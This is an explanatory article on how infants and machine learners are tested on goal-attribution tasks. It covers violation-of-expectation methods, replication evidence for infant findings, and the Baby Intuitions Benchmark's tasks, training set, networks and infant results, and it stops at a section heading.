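# Testing machine learners on infant-style goal attribution tasks

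## Goal attribution and how it is tested without words

Goal attribution means explaining an agent's behaviour by something the agent is trying to get or bring about. Adults do this all day without noticing, and infants seem to do some of it before they can talk. Since 2021, researchers have also shown machines the kind of very simple scenes that psychologists show infants, and compared the responses. The machines include neural networks, programs that infer plans from actions, and language models.

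An agent starts from the same spot eight times, and each time it goes to a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then swap places, and the observer has to guess where the agent will go next. Most adults would guess the ball. The psychologist Amanda Woodward used a version of this scene with a human hand in 1998. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned it into an animation seen from above, with plain geometric shapes for the agent and the toys. The benchmark is a set of such grid-world tasks, based on infant studies, that both infants and machines can watch.

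### What eight trips leave open

The agent may want the ball. It may want the left-hand spot, whatever happens to lie there. Or it may want nothing in particular and simply have a habit of moving left. Each of these accounts predicts the same eight trips, so eighty more trips of the same kind would not help. The swap does help. An agent that wants the ball will now go right, while one that wants the spot or moves out of habit will go left. (To tell the spot from the habit, one would have to start the agent from somewhere else.)

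An agent that still goes to the ball after the swap may be avoiding the bear rather than seeking the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants' representations of others' goals*, separated these two explanations by keeping one object on stage throughout and replacing the other on every trial. One group of 7-month-olds saw a hand always pick up the permanent object. When it then took the other one, 14 of the 16 infants looked longer than they did when it kept to its pattern. A second group saw the hand always take the new object and leave the permanent one. When the hand broke that pattern, only 4 of 16 looked longer, and a group of 14-month-olds showed no sign of expecting avoidance either. Infants seem to see the agent as approaching one object rather than avoiding the other, though either would explain its choice in the original toy swap.

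Behaviour alone does not settle the goal. The theory of reward inference has a formal version of this problem, in which even a complete record of behaviour leaves the goal open unless the observer assumes something about how the agent plans. People still settle on one explanation because they bring assumptions to the scene. The assumptions a learner holds before it sees the data are called its inductive bias, and they determine how it generalizes. An observer with no inductive bias could report that the agent has gone left eight times but could not predict its ninth move.

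Two assumptions matter most in the experiments on infants and machines. The first is that an agent has an object goal, meaning a goal tied to an object, such as a ball, wherever that object lies. The second is the efficiency expectation, that an agent will take the available path that requires the least effort to reach its goal. These were the two expectations that 11-month-olds displayed when Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*) showed them six BIB tasks over Zoom.

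The object assumption does not cover every kind of action. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) point out in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that older infants treat particular objects as the likely goals of reaching, particular places (such as the top of a hill) as those of travelling, and particular movements as those of dancing. An agent in BIB crosses a grid, which is closer to travelling than to reaching, so the object reading is less certain there than it is for a hand on a stage.

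Observers who expect an agent to move efficiently can use its route as evidence of its goal. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), 16 adults watched a dot travel through a simple maze with three marked goals and, whenever the animation paused, rated which goal it was heading for. The wall in the dot's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, people gave the goal in the bottom corner beyond the wall a lower rating than when the wall was solid, because a dot heading for that corner would have used the gap.

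### Bayes' rule for goals

Baker and colleagues call their model of this reasoning inverse planning. The observer infers a goal by considering which goals would have led a planning agent to act as it did. The model is based on Bayes' rule.

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer works out the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal, and it accounts for efficiency. Baker and colleagues compute it by having a simulated agent plan its way to each goal. Every step carries a small penalty, and the agent usually, but not always, chooses the step that keeps the total penalty lower. P(goal), the prior,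 is how plausible the goal was before anything moved. The assumption that goals concern objects belongs in the prior.

A made-up example shows how the prior and the likelihood affect the observer's conclusion. Suppose an agent wants either the ball or the left-hand spot, and goes where it wants with probability 0.9 on each trip. If the ball always lies on the left, eight trips to it have a probability of 0.9 to the eighth power, about 0.43, whichever the agent wants. The likelihoods cancel, so the observer's prior doesn't change. If she began 80% sure that the agent wants the ball, she is still 80% sure, and after the ball and the bear swap places she expects a trip to the ball with probability 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A trip to the bear has a probability of 0.26 and would surprise her more. An observer who began at 50:50 would find the two trips equally surprising.

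Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things, behave like the observer who began at 50:50. Woo and colleagues showed 20 of them a person repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, which stayed in the same places. After the toys were swapped, the infants looked for an average of 22.00 seconds when the person took the other toy and 22.02 seconds when the person took the old toy in its new position. From this result alone, we can't tell whether infants this young are undecided between toy and place or see no goal in a reach at all.

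Better evidence can tell these apart, since a prior matters less as the likelihoods diverge. In the made-up example, if the ball changes sides for four of the eight trips and the agent follows it every time, those four trips are 6,561 times as probable for an agent that wants the ball as for one that wants the spot. Even an observer who began at four to one for the spot would finish at more than 1,600 to one for the ball. Woo and colleagues gave 3-month-olds such evidence. The infants came to expect reaches for a particular toy when the person had reached for it in different places, and reaches to a particular place when the person had reached there whatever it held. At three months, then, infants already look for a goal behind a reach but lack older infants' leaning towards objects.

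### Looking time and the logic of the test

An infant cannot say which trip she expected, so psychologists time how long she looks. In the sessions that Stojnić and colleagues ran, each video froze when the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed on the screen until the infant had looked away for two seconds in a row or a minute had passed. The experimenter who recorded the looking did not know which video was playing, and the parents kept their eyes shut. Psychologists treat longer looking as surprise. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) explain in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* that "surprise" here means only that the infant has detected a violation of something she expected. Infants seldom make a surprised face then and are more likely to go still.

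A violation-of-expectation test shows an expected and an unexpected outcome and measures which one surprises the observer more. The observer first sees familiarization trials, from which it can learn how this particular agent behaves. BIB has eight of these trials, and the agent goes to the ball in each one. The order of the two outcomes varies from infant to infant, so that tiredness or boredom does not always affect responses to the same one.

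Infants also look longer at anything that looks new, so a long look at the unexpected outcome would prove very little if that outcome were also the newer picture. The designers therefore make the unexpected outcome resemble the familiarization trials more closely than the expected one does. In the toy swap, the unexpected trip to the bear follows the old path to the old spot, while the expected trip to the ball follows a path the infant has never seen. In the efficiency version, the agent first detours around an obstacle, which is then removed. The unexpected outcome is the same detour, now unnecessary, and the expected outcome is a new straight path. An infant who responded only to the look of the path would look longer at the expected outcome in both cases.

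*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) used 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months to estimate how much visual novelty and violated expectations each increase looking time. Infants looked about 1.7 seconds longer at the expected outcome than at the last trial before the test, which the paper took as the effect of visual novelty. They looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected outcome than at the expected one, which it took as the effect of a violated expectation. Studies that repeated the opening scene until infants' looking dropped off, instead of showing it a fixed number of times, found a larger novelty effect but no larger expectation effect, and older infants showed a smaller expectation effect but no smaller novelty effect. These differences are hard to reconcile with the view that infants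 look long at unexpected events merely because of how the events look. The 2.1-second estimate may be a little high, because one check for publication bias found signs that weak results were missing, though a second check found no such bias.

The toy swap also has a weakness. The agent reaches for the bear along a familiar path but has never touched the bear before, so an infant who had only registered which toy the agent touches would also look longer. The best reply comes from control experiments that Margoni and colleagues review. If the bear was absent during the opening trials, or hidden from the agent, infants later looked equally at both outcomes, although the agent had handled the ball in the same way. The agent had seen no alternative to the ball, so infants had no preference to infer. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, answers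 "not anymore", arguing that the method as a whole relies on too many questionable assumptions.

In these tests, the "expected" outcome is the one infants predict, and their predictions can be wrong. Margoni and colleagues report that infants of seven and a half months are surprised when a box stays balanced on a narrow support under its middle, although a box can balance that way. The toy swap has no right answer, because the agent could be fond of the left-hand spot. A machine that registers more surprise at the trip to the ball has generalized from eight trips in a way that infants do not, but it has made no logical error.

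### Who the observers are, and why it matters

Because the test needs no words, very different observers can take it. Infants respond by looking, and adults give ratings. For a neural network trained to predict what happens next in a video, the surprise score is its prediction error on the test scene. An inverse planner computes probabilities using Bayes' rule. Language models are an exception, since they usually receive a description of the scene and answer in text.

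Programmers write inductive biases into an inverse planner as a prior over goals and a model of planning. A neural network acquires its biases from its architecture and training examples, so they are hard to identify in advance. Gandhi and colleagues see the violation-of-expectation format as an advantage here because each test contrasts the human-like interpretation with a specific simpler one, such as "it goes where it went before". A failure therefore also gives a clue to what the machine has learned instead.

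Goal attribution matters in practice for machines that are meant to act for people. Gandhi and colleagues observe that most machine-learning systems aim only to predict outcomes such as clicks and likes, without learning about the goals behind them. That works as long as the surroundings stay the same. Suppose a household robot has watched someone take the blue mug from the left-hand hook every morning, and one day the mugs have switched hooks. If the robot has learned which hook the person reaches for rather than which mug they want, it will bring the wrong mug, even though all its earlier predictions were correct. Value learning, in which a machine infers what people want in order to act on it, faces the same problem as the toy swap whenever circumstances change.

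A machine that infers goals also has to handle failed actions. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that people can infer a goal even from actions that fail to achieve it, and that this lets them step in and help. A robot that assumed every result was intended would conclude that someone who knocked over a cup of coffee meant to spill it.

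## The infant experiments and how well they replicate

Machine tests of goal attribution are based mainly on two infant experiments from the 1990s. One showed a hand reaching for a toy, and the other showed a figure making a detour around an obstacle. When Stojnić and colleagues tested infants on BIB, they started with these two scenes because earlier results on them had been consistent. Most of the earlier support comes from conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different materials. Direct replications, which repeat the original procedure as closely as possible, are rarer. Both kinds use small samples, often 16 to 24 infants per group.

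### A hand, a rod and a fish

In Woodward's 1998 experiments, infants watched an actor repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two toys sitting side by side on a stage. Once their looking time dropped (habituation), Woodward swapped the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy in the old position than when she grasped the same toy in its new position. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. In a later experiment, 6-month-olds showed the same pattern as the 9-month-olds.

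Woodward also replaced the actor with an inanimate object. One group of 9-month-olds saw an object roughly the size of the actor's arm touch the toy, and they did not look longer when the object went to the other toy. The 6-month-olds saw an object with digits that moved to grasp the toy, and they did not look longer either. Another control ruled out that infants were reacting to how the toy looked when the hand covered part of it.

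The non-human control raises a problem for benchmarks like BIB, whose agents are plain shapes. If infants attribute goals only to people, they should not attribute one to a shape that slides across a grid. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues, 2019) describes two positions. On the "human first" view, infants understand human actions earliest, because they can perform such actions themselves or have often seen people perform them. On the "all agents" view, infants attribute goals to anything that behaves like an agent, for instance by starting to move on its own or by reaching the same goal in different ways.

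Looking times mostly favour the second view. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) showed infants an animated fish that swam to one of two objects. After the objects changed places, 19 of 24 infants looked longer when the fish took its old path to the new object than when it took a new path to the old object. Average looking times were 9.57 and 7.30 seconds, respectively. The fish moved by itself, which may be the feature Woodward's inanimate objects lacked. BIB's shapes also move by themselves, and 11-month-olds responded to them as Woodward's infants had responded to a hand. This happened in the pilot reported in *Evaluating infants' reasoning about agents using the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* and again in a preregistered repeat.

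The looking-time result for object goals has held up across hands, fish and geometric shapes. Feiman and colleagues added another conceptual replication with 7-month-olds, in an approach condition where a hand kept choosing the one object that was always present. The effect has a lower age limit, since Woo and colleagues found that 3-month-olds looked equally at both outcomes unless they had first seen the toy change places.

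### Detours, needed and needless

The efficiency expectation goes back to a 1995 habituation study, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed infants a computer animation in which a figure took a roundabout path past a barrier to reach another figure on the far side of the screen. They then removed the barrier. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the figure repeated its roundabout path than when it went straight across, although only the straight path was new to them.

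A comparison group saw the same roundabout movement with the barrier out of the way, so the detour served no purpose. These infants did not later expect a straight path. Both groups saw the same two endings, but only one group treated them differently, which rules out the explanation that infants just enjoy watching things take winding paths.

*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), by members of the same research group, reports the effect at nine months and interprets it without assuming that infants attribute mental states to the figure. It gives the example of a chicken crossing the road, which one can explain by the outcome ("to get to the other side") or by the chicken's wanting to be there. The paper argues that infants begin with the first kind of explanation, which links an action to an outcome and the obstacles in between, and later extend it into the second.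 On that reading, a 9-month-old can expect an efficient path without having any idea that the figure wants anything. A machine could likewise match her looking times without representing desires.

Infants can also reason in the other direction, from a movement to its likely ending. In *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, Wagner and Carey treat this link as essential to the theory that György Gergely and Gergely Csibra built on the detour results. Wagner and Carey's experiment was a conceptual replication of a 2003 study from Gergely and Csibra's group, with an added control for the amount of motion on the screen.

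Infants normally need to see an agent choose between two objects before they treat one as its goal, but nine-month-olds can also infer the goal from an efficient detour. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, an agent repeatedly went around a wall to reach the only object in the scene, and a second object was added for the test. Infants who had seen this necessary detour looked longer when the agent switched to the new object. In a group that saw only a short wall, which gave the agent less reason for the detour, 8 of 16 infants looked longer at the switch, as expected by chance. The agent had gone to the same object in both groups, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference.

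Studies disagree about whether infants expect an agent that has moved inefficiently to move efficiently later. In the 1995 study, the comparison group had no expectation about such an agent once the obstacle disappeared. Liu and Spelke (2017) found that 6-month-olds did expect it to move efficiently. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Liu and Spelke introduced a new obstacle at test, whereas the earlier study removed an old one. Infants may treat a new obstacle as a new situation and return to a default assumption that agents move efficiently. When the old obstacle is removed, they may continue to see this particular agent as inefficient. This explanation is plausible but untested, and BIB, which changed both the number and the position of obstacles, gave no clear answer. Designers of a machine test therefore have to choose a "correct" response without infant evidence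 to settle the question.

### Whose goal, and by what means

If one agent keeps choosing the ball, a second agent may still prefer the bear. Buresh and Woodward (2007) is the study usually cited as evidence that infants understand this. An infant who does should be more surprised when the original agent goes to the bear than when a new agent does. A new agent attracts attention simply by being new, so the studies that found that infants treat goals as agent-specific put the new agent in both test outcomes. BIB put its new agent only in the expected outcome, which may explain why 11-month-olds showed no reliable difference between the outcomes.

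*Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* argues that infants assume each individual acts coherently. Infants saw a hand in a white glove gather three toy blocks one by one and reach for a fourth, but a hand in a black glove caught its wrist. A screen hid whose hands they were. The scene is puzzling only if both hands belong to one person. The paper's argument agrees with the idea that goals belong to particular agents, but its experiment does not repeat Buresh and Woodward's.

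*Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reviews evidence that actions that serve as means to an end develop later than direct reaching. When an actor opens a box that contains a toy, toddlers and older infants infer that her goal is the toy, while younger infants do not. Infants' own actions show the same gap. Some infants are strong enough to pull a blanket towards them but fail to do so when a toy they want lies on it out of reach.

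Sommerville and Woodward (2005) linked infants' own ability to pull a cloth to get a toy with their ability to recognize that goal in someone else. Infants watched an actor pull one of two cloths to get the toy on it. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the actor pulled the same cloth to get the other toy than when she pulled the other cloth to get the same toy, so they had taken the toy, rather than the cloth, to be her goal. Ten-month-olds who usually pulled cloths on purpose to get toys showed the same pattern, while those who rarely did so looked longer when she pulled the other cloth.

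Experience may also matter for unfamiliar tools. In the studies where infants understood tool use, the tool was either familiar, such as a cloth, or a new one they had been allowed to handle. BIB's key was new to the infants, who never touched it, and they showed no expectation that the agent would skip it once it was unnecessary. Stojnić and colleagues leave open whether the infants failed to reason about means and ends or simply did not see what the key was for. A machine could fail the same task for either reason.

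### Where infants look before the hand arrives

Looking time measures an infant's response to a finished action, while eye-tracking can detect an expectation earlier by recording where the infant looks before the agent gets there. Cannon and Woodward (2012) showed 11-month-olds a hand grasping the same one of two toys three times, then swapped the toys' positions. The hand then set out again but stopped before its direction was clear. They reported that the infants looked towards the toy it had grasped before, in its new position. Infants did not do this when shown a mechanical claw instead of a hand.

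Ganglmayer and colleagues tried to reproduce this result in two laboratories. In the first, 144 infants aged 12 months took part in five experiments. The researchers began with the animated fish from the 2012 study and changed the films step by step until they had a close copy of Cannon and Woodward's. The original films were not available, so they filmed a new hand, a red ball and a green frog. In the second laboratory, 34 infants aged 11 months watched both a reaching hand and a cartoon pig that walked along a forked path.

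Across the six experiments, infants made 681 anticipatory looks, 423 to the old location and 258 to the old object. The pooled correlation was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.38 to −0.09), where a negative value means a bias towards the location. So these infants anticipated paths more than goals. They did not reliably favour the object in any of the six experiments.

The direct replication is less clear-cut than the pooled figure. Its 32 infants made 66 looks to the location and 44 to the object. That difference is statistically significant only if each look is treated as independent, but a single infant could contribute up to four. When the researchers analysed the data as Cannon and Woodward had, the infants performed at chance. They excluded another 22 infants, 14 of them because the eye-tracker recorded too little of their gaze. The study failed to replicate the 2012 finding, but it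 is weak evidence that infants expect the hand to return to the old location. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists it in its replication atlas as the only recorded attempt to repeat the 2012 study.

Ganglmayer and colleagues also tested 35 adults. In the test with the reaching hand, the adults too looked first towards the old location, but with the cartoon pig they looked towards the familiar goal. Adults presumably understand that a person can want a ball, so their eye movements in the hand test cannot simply reflect the goals they attribute. An earlier study with a similar hand film found that adults do look ahead to the goal, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. Children of 32 months looked to the old location in both tests.

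### Why the two measures disagree

In the fish study, infants' looking times favoured the object, but their anticipatory gaze at 9 and 12 months followed the old path, even though the scenes were much the same. The difference therefore cannot come entirely from how separate laboratories recruit infants or make films.

Time pressure is one likely cause. Researchers measure an infant's looking time after she has seen what the agent did, so she can compare it with what came before. To anticipate the agent, she must choose where to look before it arrives, often within a second or two. She may remember both the path and the object but rely on the path when she has to be quick. Ganglmayer and colleagues cite a study that fits this account, in which 15-month-olds were slower to start looking at the goal than at the old location. Three-year-olds and adults who watched the fish looked ahead to the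 goal.

What infants experience before the test also matters. Children did look ahead to the goal in studies where it changed position during the learning trials, which separates the object from the place. Infants have also anticipated goals when the film showed a whole person at a table rather than a disembodied hand from above, and 8-month-olds have done so after practising a reach themselves. These results do not contradict the failed replication, but they suggest that anticipating goals depends on circumstances and does not appear all at once at some age.

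Infants can also apparently keep track of where an agent's goal object is without remembering what it looks like. Applin and Kibbe (2019) hid both objects before the agent moved, and infants still looked ahead to where the goal object was hidden. But when the researchers removed a screen to reveal either the original object or the wrong one, the infants' looking gave no sign that they had remembered what either object looked like.

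A neural network's surprise score is a prediction error, so it is more like anticipatory gaze than looking time. A model that expects an agent to repeat its old path may therefore match infants' anticipatory gaze but not their looking times. The benchmarks use looking times as their standard, so the result of the comparison depends on that choice.

### Helpers, hinderers and what an agent knows

Some later machine tasks are based on findings about social judgement, for which the infant evidence is weaker. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had infants watch one character help a protagonist and another hinder it, and reported that the infants then preferred the helper. The finding became well known as evidence of a very early moral sense.

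ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, has since tested infants' preference for helpers on a much larger scale. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report that infants chose the helper 49.34% of the time, no different from chance, in a final sample of 567 infants from 37 laboratories. A preference as strong as the one in the early reports should have shown up easily in a sample of that size.

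Margoni and Surian pooled earlier studies of infants' preference for prosocial characters and found evidence of publication bias, so the published effects were probably too large. Among experiments with 16 infants, the usual sample size, the spread of results suggested that some laboratories had not published studies with disappointing results. Effects were larger when the characters gave and took things than when they helped and hindered.

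The ManyBabies study did not find that infants prefer helpers, but this does not show that they fail to recognise the protagonist's goal. An infant could understand that a climber wants to reach the top of a hill and still not care who pushed it up. A machine benchmark that treats preference for the helper as the infant-like response relies on a finding that 37 laboratories could not reproduce.

Studies of what infants understand about other people's beliefs have had similar problems. Several used anticipatory gaze to argue that children under three expect an agent to act on a false belief, for example by searching where it last saw an object. Ganglmayer and colleagues list several failed attempts to replicate such findings. In one preregistered attempt, a group of 115 adults showed the effect but a group of 78 children aged 25 months did not. Many participants also failed to anticipate the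 agent's actions correctly in the familiarization trials, which involved no false belief, so the task may have been a poor measure.

Another ManyBabies project has returned to the simpler question of whether infants and adults expect different behaviour from an agent that knows where something is and one that does not. It tests this using anticipatory gaze. A child who cannot tell knowledge from ignorance is unlikely to be able to reason about false beliefs, so this distinction should be tested first. Benchmarks that score machines on false belief do not include this earlier test.

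### The dispute over looking time itself

Markus Paulus, who wants infant psychology to abandon the violation-of-expectation method, also co-authored the two-laboratory gaze study. That study interprets infants' expectations in terms of simple regularities. On this view, an infant who has seen a movement several times expects to see it again and need not think about goals. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon defend the violation-of-expectation method, provided that suitable control conditions rule out simpler causes.

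Woodward's infants looked longer at the familiar movement, so a regularity about movements cannot explain their looking times. A critic can still reply that the infants merely learned to associate the hand with the ball.

Woodward answers this objection in a later review. Infants respond differently when the agent shows no signs of being alive or when the action is ambiguous, even though the agent still touches the object repeatedly. If contact alone formed the association, it should form in those cases too. The same evidence counts against the suggestion that a grasping hand simply draws attention to the toy. Woodward adds that infants' own actions are selective in the same way by seven months, so the evidence does not depend entirely on how long they look. The short-wall group described above and the controls in which an agent had only one object to choose also strengthen her case.

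Her reply is weaker against the possibility that infants have learned a more sophisticated regularity. An infant could learn from daily life that hands tend to return to things they have closed on, and that sticks do not. That infant would pass Woodward's test and its non-human control by statistical learning. Whether this counts as goal attribution depends partly on how the term is defined. Relatedly, Ganglmayer and colleagues observe that a "goal" in the ordinary sense refers to a desire, which neither looking time nor gaze demonstrates directly.

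The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret, because infants look longer at new things in some experiments and at familiar things in others. A researcher who finds longer looking at the expected outcome may reinterpret it afterwards as a preference for the familiar, and then almost any difference can support the hypothesis. *What's in a Looking Time Preference?*, a registered report, addresses this problem, which it calls "sign error". Preregistration limits it by fixing the predicted direction in advance, as Stojnić and colleagues did for their second experiment. Many of the older studies were not preregistered.

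The meta-analysis of 76 studies that compared visual novelty with violated expectations gives the defenders their broadest support. It was preregistered and included unpublished work, and in most of the studies the experimenters were unaware of the conditions. But it pooled experiments about physical objects with experiments about people, so it supports the method in general more than it supports any one finding about goals.

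Paulus's case is strongest where the evidence comes from a few small studies or a single measure. It is much weaker for object goals and needless detours, where different laboratories have found the same pattern with different agents and have tested the obvious alternatives. The controls show that infants respond to how an action relates to an object or an obstacle, although they do not prove that infants think about desires. The machine benchmarks rely mainly on these two findings and require only that infants respond in this way.

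Each grade in the table applies to the finding as worded in the left-hand column. "Strong" means that studies from different laboratories, using different materials, have repeatedly supported the finding, with controls for simpler explanations. It does not mean that a large multi-laboratory project has confirmed it.

| Finding | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Infants look longer when an agent switches to a new object than when it takes a new path to the old one (from about 5 or 6 months) | Woodward (1998); conceptual replications with hands, a fish and BIB's shapes, including Daum and colleagues and Feiman and colleagues | Strong |
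| Infants look longer at a detour that has become needless (9 to 12 months) | Gergely and colleagues; later animations, including those of Stojnić and colleagues | Strong |
| Infants infer the goal behind a familiar means, such as pulling a cloth (about 12 months) | Sommerville and Woodward (2005); studies reviewed by Woo; no effect with BIB's unfamiliar key | Moderate |
| Infants treat a goal as belonging to one agent | Buresh and Woodward (2007); no reliable effect on BIB, where the new agent was a distraction | Limited |
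| Infants expect a previously inefficient agent to become efficient | Liu and Spelke (2017) for a new obstacle; the opposite result when an old obstacle disappears | Mixed |
| Infants look ahead to the old object in its new place (11 to 12 months) | Cannon and Woodward (2012); failed direct replication by Ganglmayer and colleagues; some success with other procedures | Weak |
| Children under three anticipate actions that rest on a false belief | Early positive reports; several failed replications | Weak |
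| Infants prefer helpers to hinderers | Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007); chance performance across 37 laboratories in Lucca and colleagues | Not supported by the largest test |

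## Eleven-month-olds and three neural networks on the same videos

BIB centers on the two best-supported infant findings, which concern object goals and needless detours. Earlier infant studies had used live hands, puppets and cartoons, which made it hard to compare a failure in one study with a success in another. Gandhi and colleagues built all of BIB's tasks from the same shapes and obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. A program generates the scenes, so it can produce the thousands of examples a neural network needs for training. Stojnić and colleagues then gave the tasks to 11-month-olds and to three neural networks.

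### Six tasks in one grid world

Every task begins with eight familiarization trials and ends with a pair of test outcomes.

| Task | Familiarization trials | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object goal | The agent goes to the same one of two objects, which keep roughly the same places | It goes to that object in its new place | It goes to the other object, which now lies in the old place |
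| New agent | The agent goes to the same one of two objects, which turn up in varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
| Blocked goal | As in the new-agent task | The agent goes to the other object while obstacles enclose its usual one | It goes to the other object although it could reach its usual one |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes the shortest path round an obstacle | With the obstacle gone or replaced, it takes the new shortest path | It takes a path that is now needlessly long |
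| Inefficient agent | The agent makes the same detours with nothing in its way | It takes the shortest path | It takes a needlessly long path |
| Key | The agent fetches a key, removes a green barrier around an object and goes to the object | With the barrier absent or out of the way, it goes straight to the object | It goes to the key |

In some rows, "expected" only means less surprising than the alternative. An observer who has never seen the new agent has no reason to predict its choice, so to pass that task she only needs to be less surprised by the new agent's trip than by the original agent's change of object. The same applies to the blocked goal.

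Stojnić and colleagues picked the clearest examples of each task for the infants. According to an earlier draft, they matched the videos within each pair. In the object-goal task, the two objects were the same distance from the agent. In the efficiency tasks, the goal was farther away when the agent took the short path, so both trips lasted equally long and infants had no extra movement to watch in the unexpected outcome.

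### Training without any surprises

An 11-month-old has watched people for most of a year, while an untrained network has seen nothing. Gandhi and colleagues therefore supply 28,000 training episodes, each with eight familiarization trials and a ninth trial to predict. They come from four simpler tasks:

- In 10,000 episodes, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. These teach a network how agents move and how obstacles affect their paths.
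- In another 10,000, two objects lie right beside the agent, which always takes the same one. A network can learn here that agents have consistent preferences.
- In 4,000, one object lies close to the agent, and at some point a new agent takes the first one's place.
- In the last 4,000, a green barrier shuts the agent in with a key. It puts the key in a lock, the barrier disappears and the agent goes to the object.

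The test tasks recombine these pieces. In training, a network learns about agents crossing the grid from videos with one object, and about agents preferring an object from videos with two objects within easy reach. It has to combine the two to pass the object-goal task. In the key task, the barrier encloses the object instead of the agent.

All the training episodes end in the expected way, so a network has to learn how agents normally behave and then show a larger error when a test video departs from that. If the training set had included unexpected endings labeled as such, a network could have learned to sort the videos by a superficial visual cue without predicting what agents do. Like the networks, infants aren't told which outcomes should surprise them.

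The training set has a weakness. Gandhi and colleagues note that only the episodes with two objects require a network to use the familiarization trials. In the other three tasks, the current frame gives enough information to predict the next move, so nearly two-thirds of the training doesn't require a network to learn anything about the particular agent in the video.

### From video to surprise score

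The networks' basic design comes from ToMnet ("Theory of Mind Net"), introduced by Rabinowitz and colleagues in 2018. ToMnet learns by watching agents, without controlling them or receiving rewards. It condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, called a characteristic embedding, which it uses to help predict what the agent will do next. The designers don't specify which numbers should represent goals or habits. Gandhi and colleagues point out that ToMnet was tested on episodes from the same distribution as its training episodes, which makes it hard to judge how abstract its knowledge was. BIB's test scenes are designed to differ from its training scenes.

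Two of the three BIB networks use behavioural cloning, which means they learn to copy the agent's moves. The third predicts video. All three go through the same steps.

1. The network samples the familiarization videos at three frames per second and turns each frame into a list of numbers. The behavioural-cloning networks also receive the agent's move at each frame, measured as its change in position.
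2. It summarises what it has seen. The network called BC-RNN reads up to 30 frames of a trial in order, using a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. BC-MLP processes each frame and move separately and averages the results, so it keeps no record of their order. The video network reads frames in order, like BC-RNN, but without the moves.
3. It averages over the eight trials to get one description of the agent. This has 32 numbers in the behavioural-cloning networks and 16 in the video network.
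4. It combines this description with the current frame of the test video and makes a prediction. The behavioural-cloning networks predict the agent's next move, and the video network predicts every pixel of the next frame.
5. It repeats the prediction for each frame of the test video. The largest error becomes the surprise score.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried training a network by reinforcement learning on recorded behaviour, with an artificial reward for being near the goal. They dropped it because it did no better than behavioural cloning.

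Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the unexpected outcome gets a higher surprise score than the expected one. If a network's largest error is 0.02 when the agent goes to its usual object and 0.05 when it goes to the other one, the pair counts as correct. Errors of 0.049 and 0.050 would count the same, because only the order matters. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The largest error suits these scenes because a surprising trip may contain only one or two surprising moments. A three-second video has about nine frames. If a network makes an error of 0.50 when the agent turns the wrong way and 0.02 on the other eight frames, its average error is only 0.07. A trip with an error of 0.08 on every frame would have a higher average. Gandhi and colleagues give a more practical reason for using the largest error, which is that averages consistently produced lower scores. The published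 accuracies therefore somewhat favor the networks, so the scoring method is less likely to explain their failures.

### What the infants expected

In Experiment 1, 26 infants took part in 48 sessions, 24 for the object-goal task and 24 for the efficient-agent task. They looked longer at the unexpected outcome in both tasks (p = .040 for object goals and p = .016 for efficiency).

The efficiency result appears to contain a misprint. Stojnić and colleagues report F(1, 23) = 2.60, p = .016, but that F value gives a p value of about .12, which would not be significant. A t value of 2.60 with 23 degrees of freedom does give .016. The accepted manuscript has the same mismatch, so it did not arise in typesetting. *Evaluating infants' reasoning about agents using the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, the abstract on the pilot, also gives p = .016 for a group of 24. Most likely the p value is right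 and the paper printed a t value instead of the F value, which would be about 6.8.

Experiment 2 was larger and preregistered. Its 58 infants completed 288 usable sessions, with 47 to 49 infants per task, and 32 infants completed all six tasks. The researchers excluded another 39 sessions, mostly for technical problems or because the infant hardly looked. They excluded two of these after the fact for looks longer than 40 seconds, but the people who chose that cut-off did not know which task or outcome the looks came from.

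Infants again looked longer when the agent switched to the other object (p = .049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = .008). They showed no reliable difference on the tasks with a new agent (p = .071), a blocked goal (p = .891), an inefficient agent (p = .119) or a key (p = .853), though with the new agent they tended to look longer at the *expected* outcome. Across all six tasks combined, infants did not look reliably longer at unexpected outcomes (p = .133).

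With six tests, the p value of .049 for the object-goal result on BIB is weak evidence by itself. A simple correction for multiple testing would require a value below about .008. The object-goal result misses that threshold by a wide margin, and the efficiency result only just meets it. The object-goal finding is more convincing than this suggests because Experiment 1 found the same effect, and the older studies with hands and fish gave a reason to predict it.

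### Four tasks without a clear result

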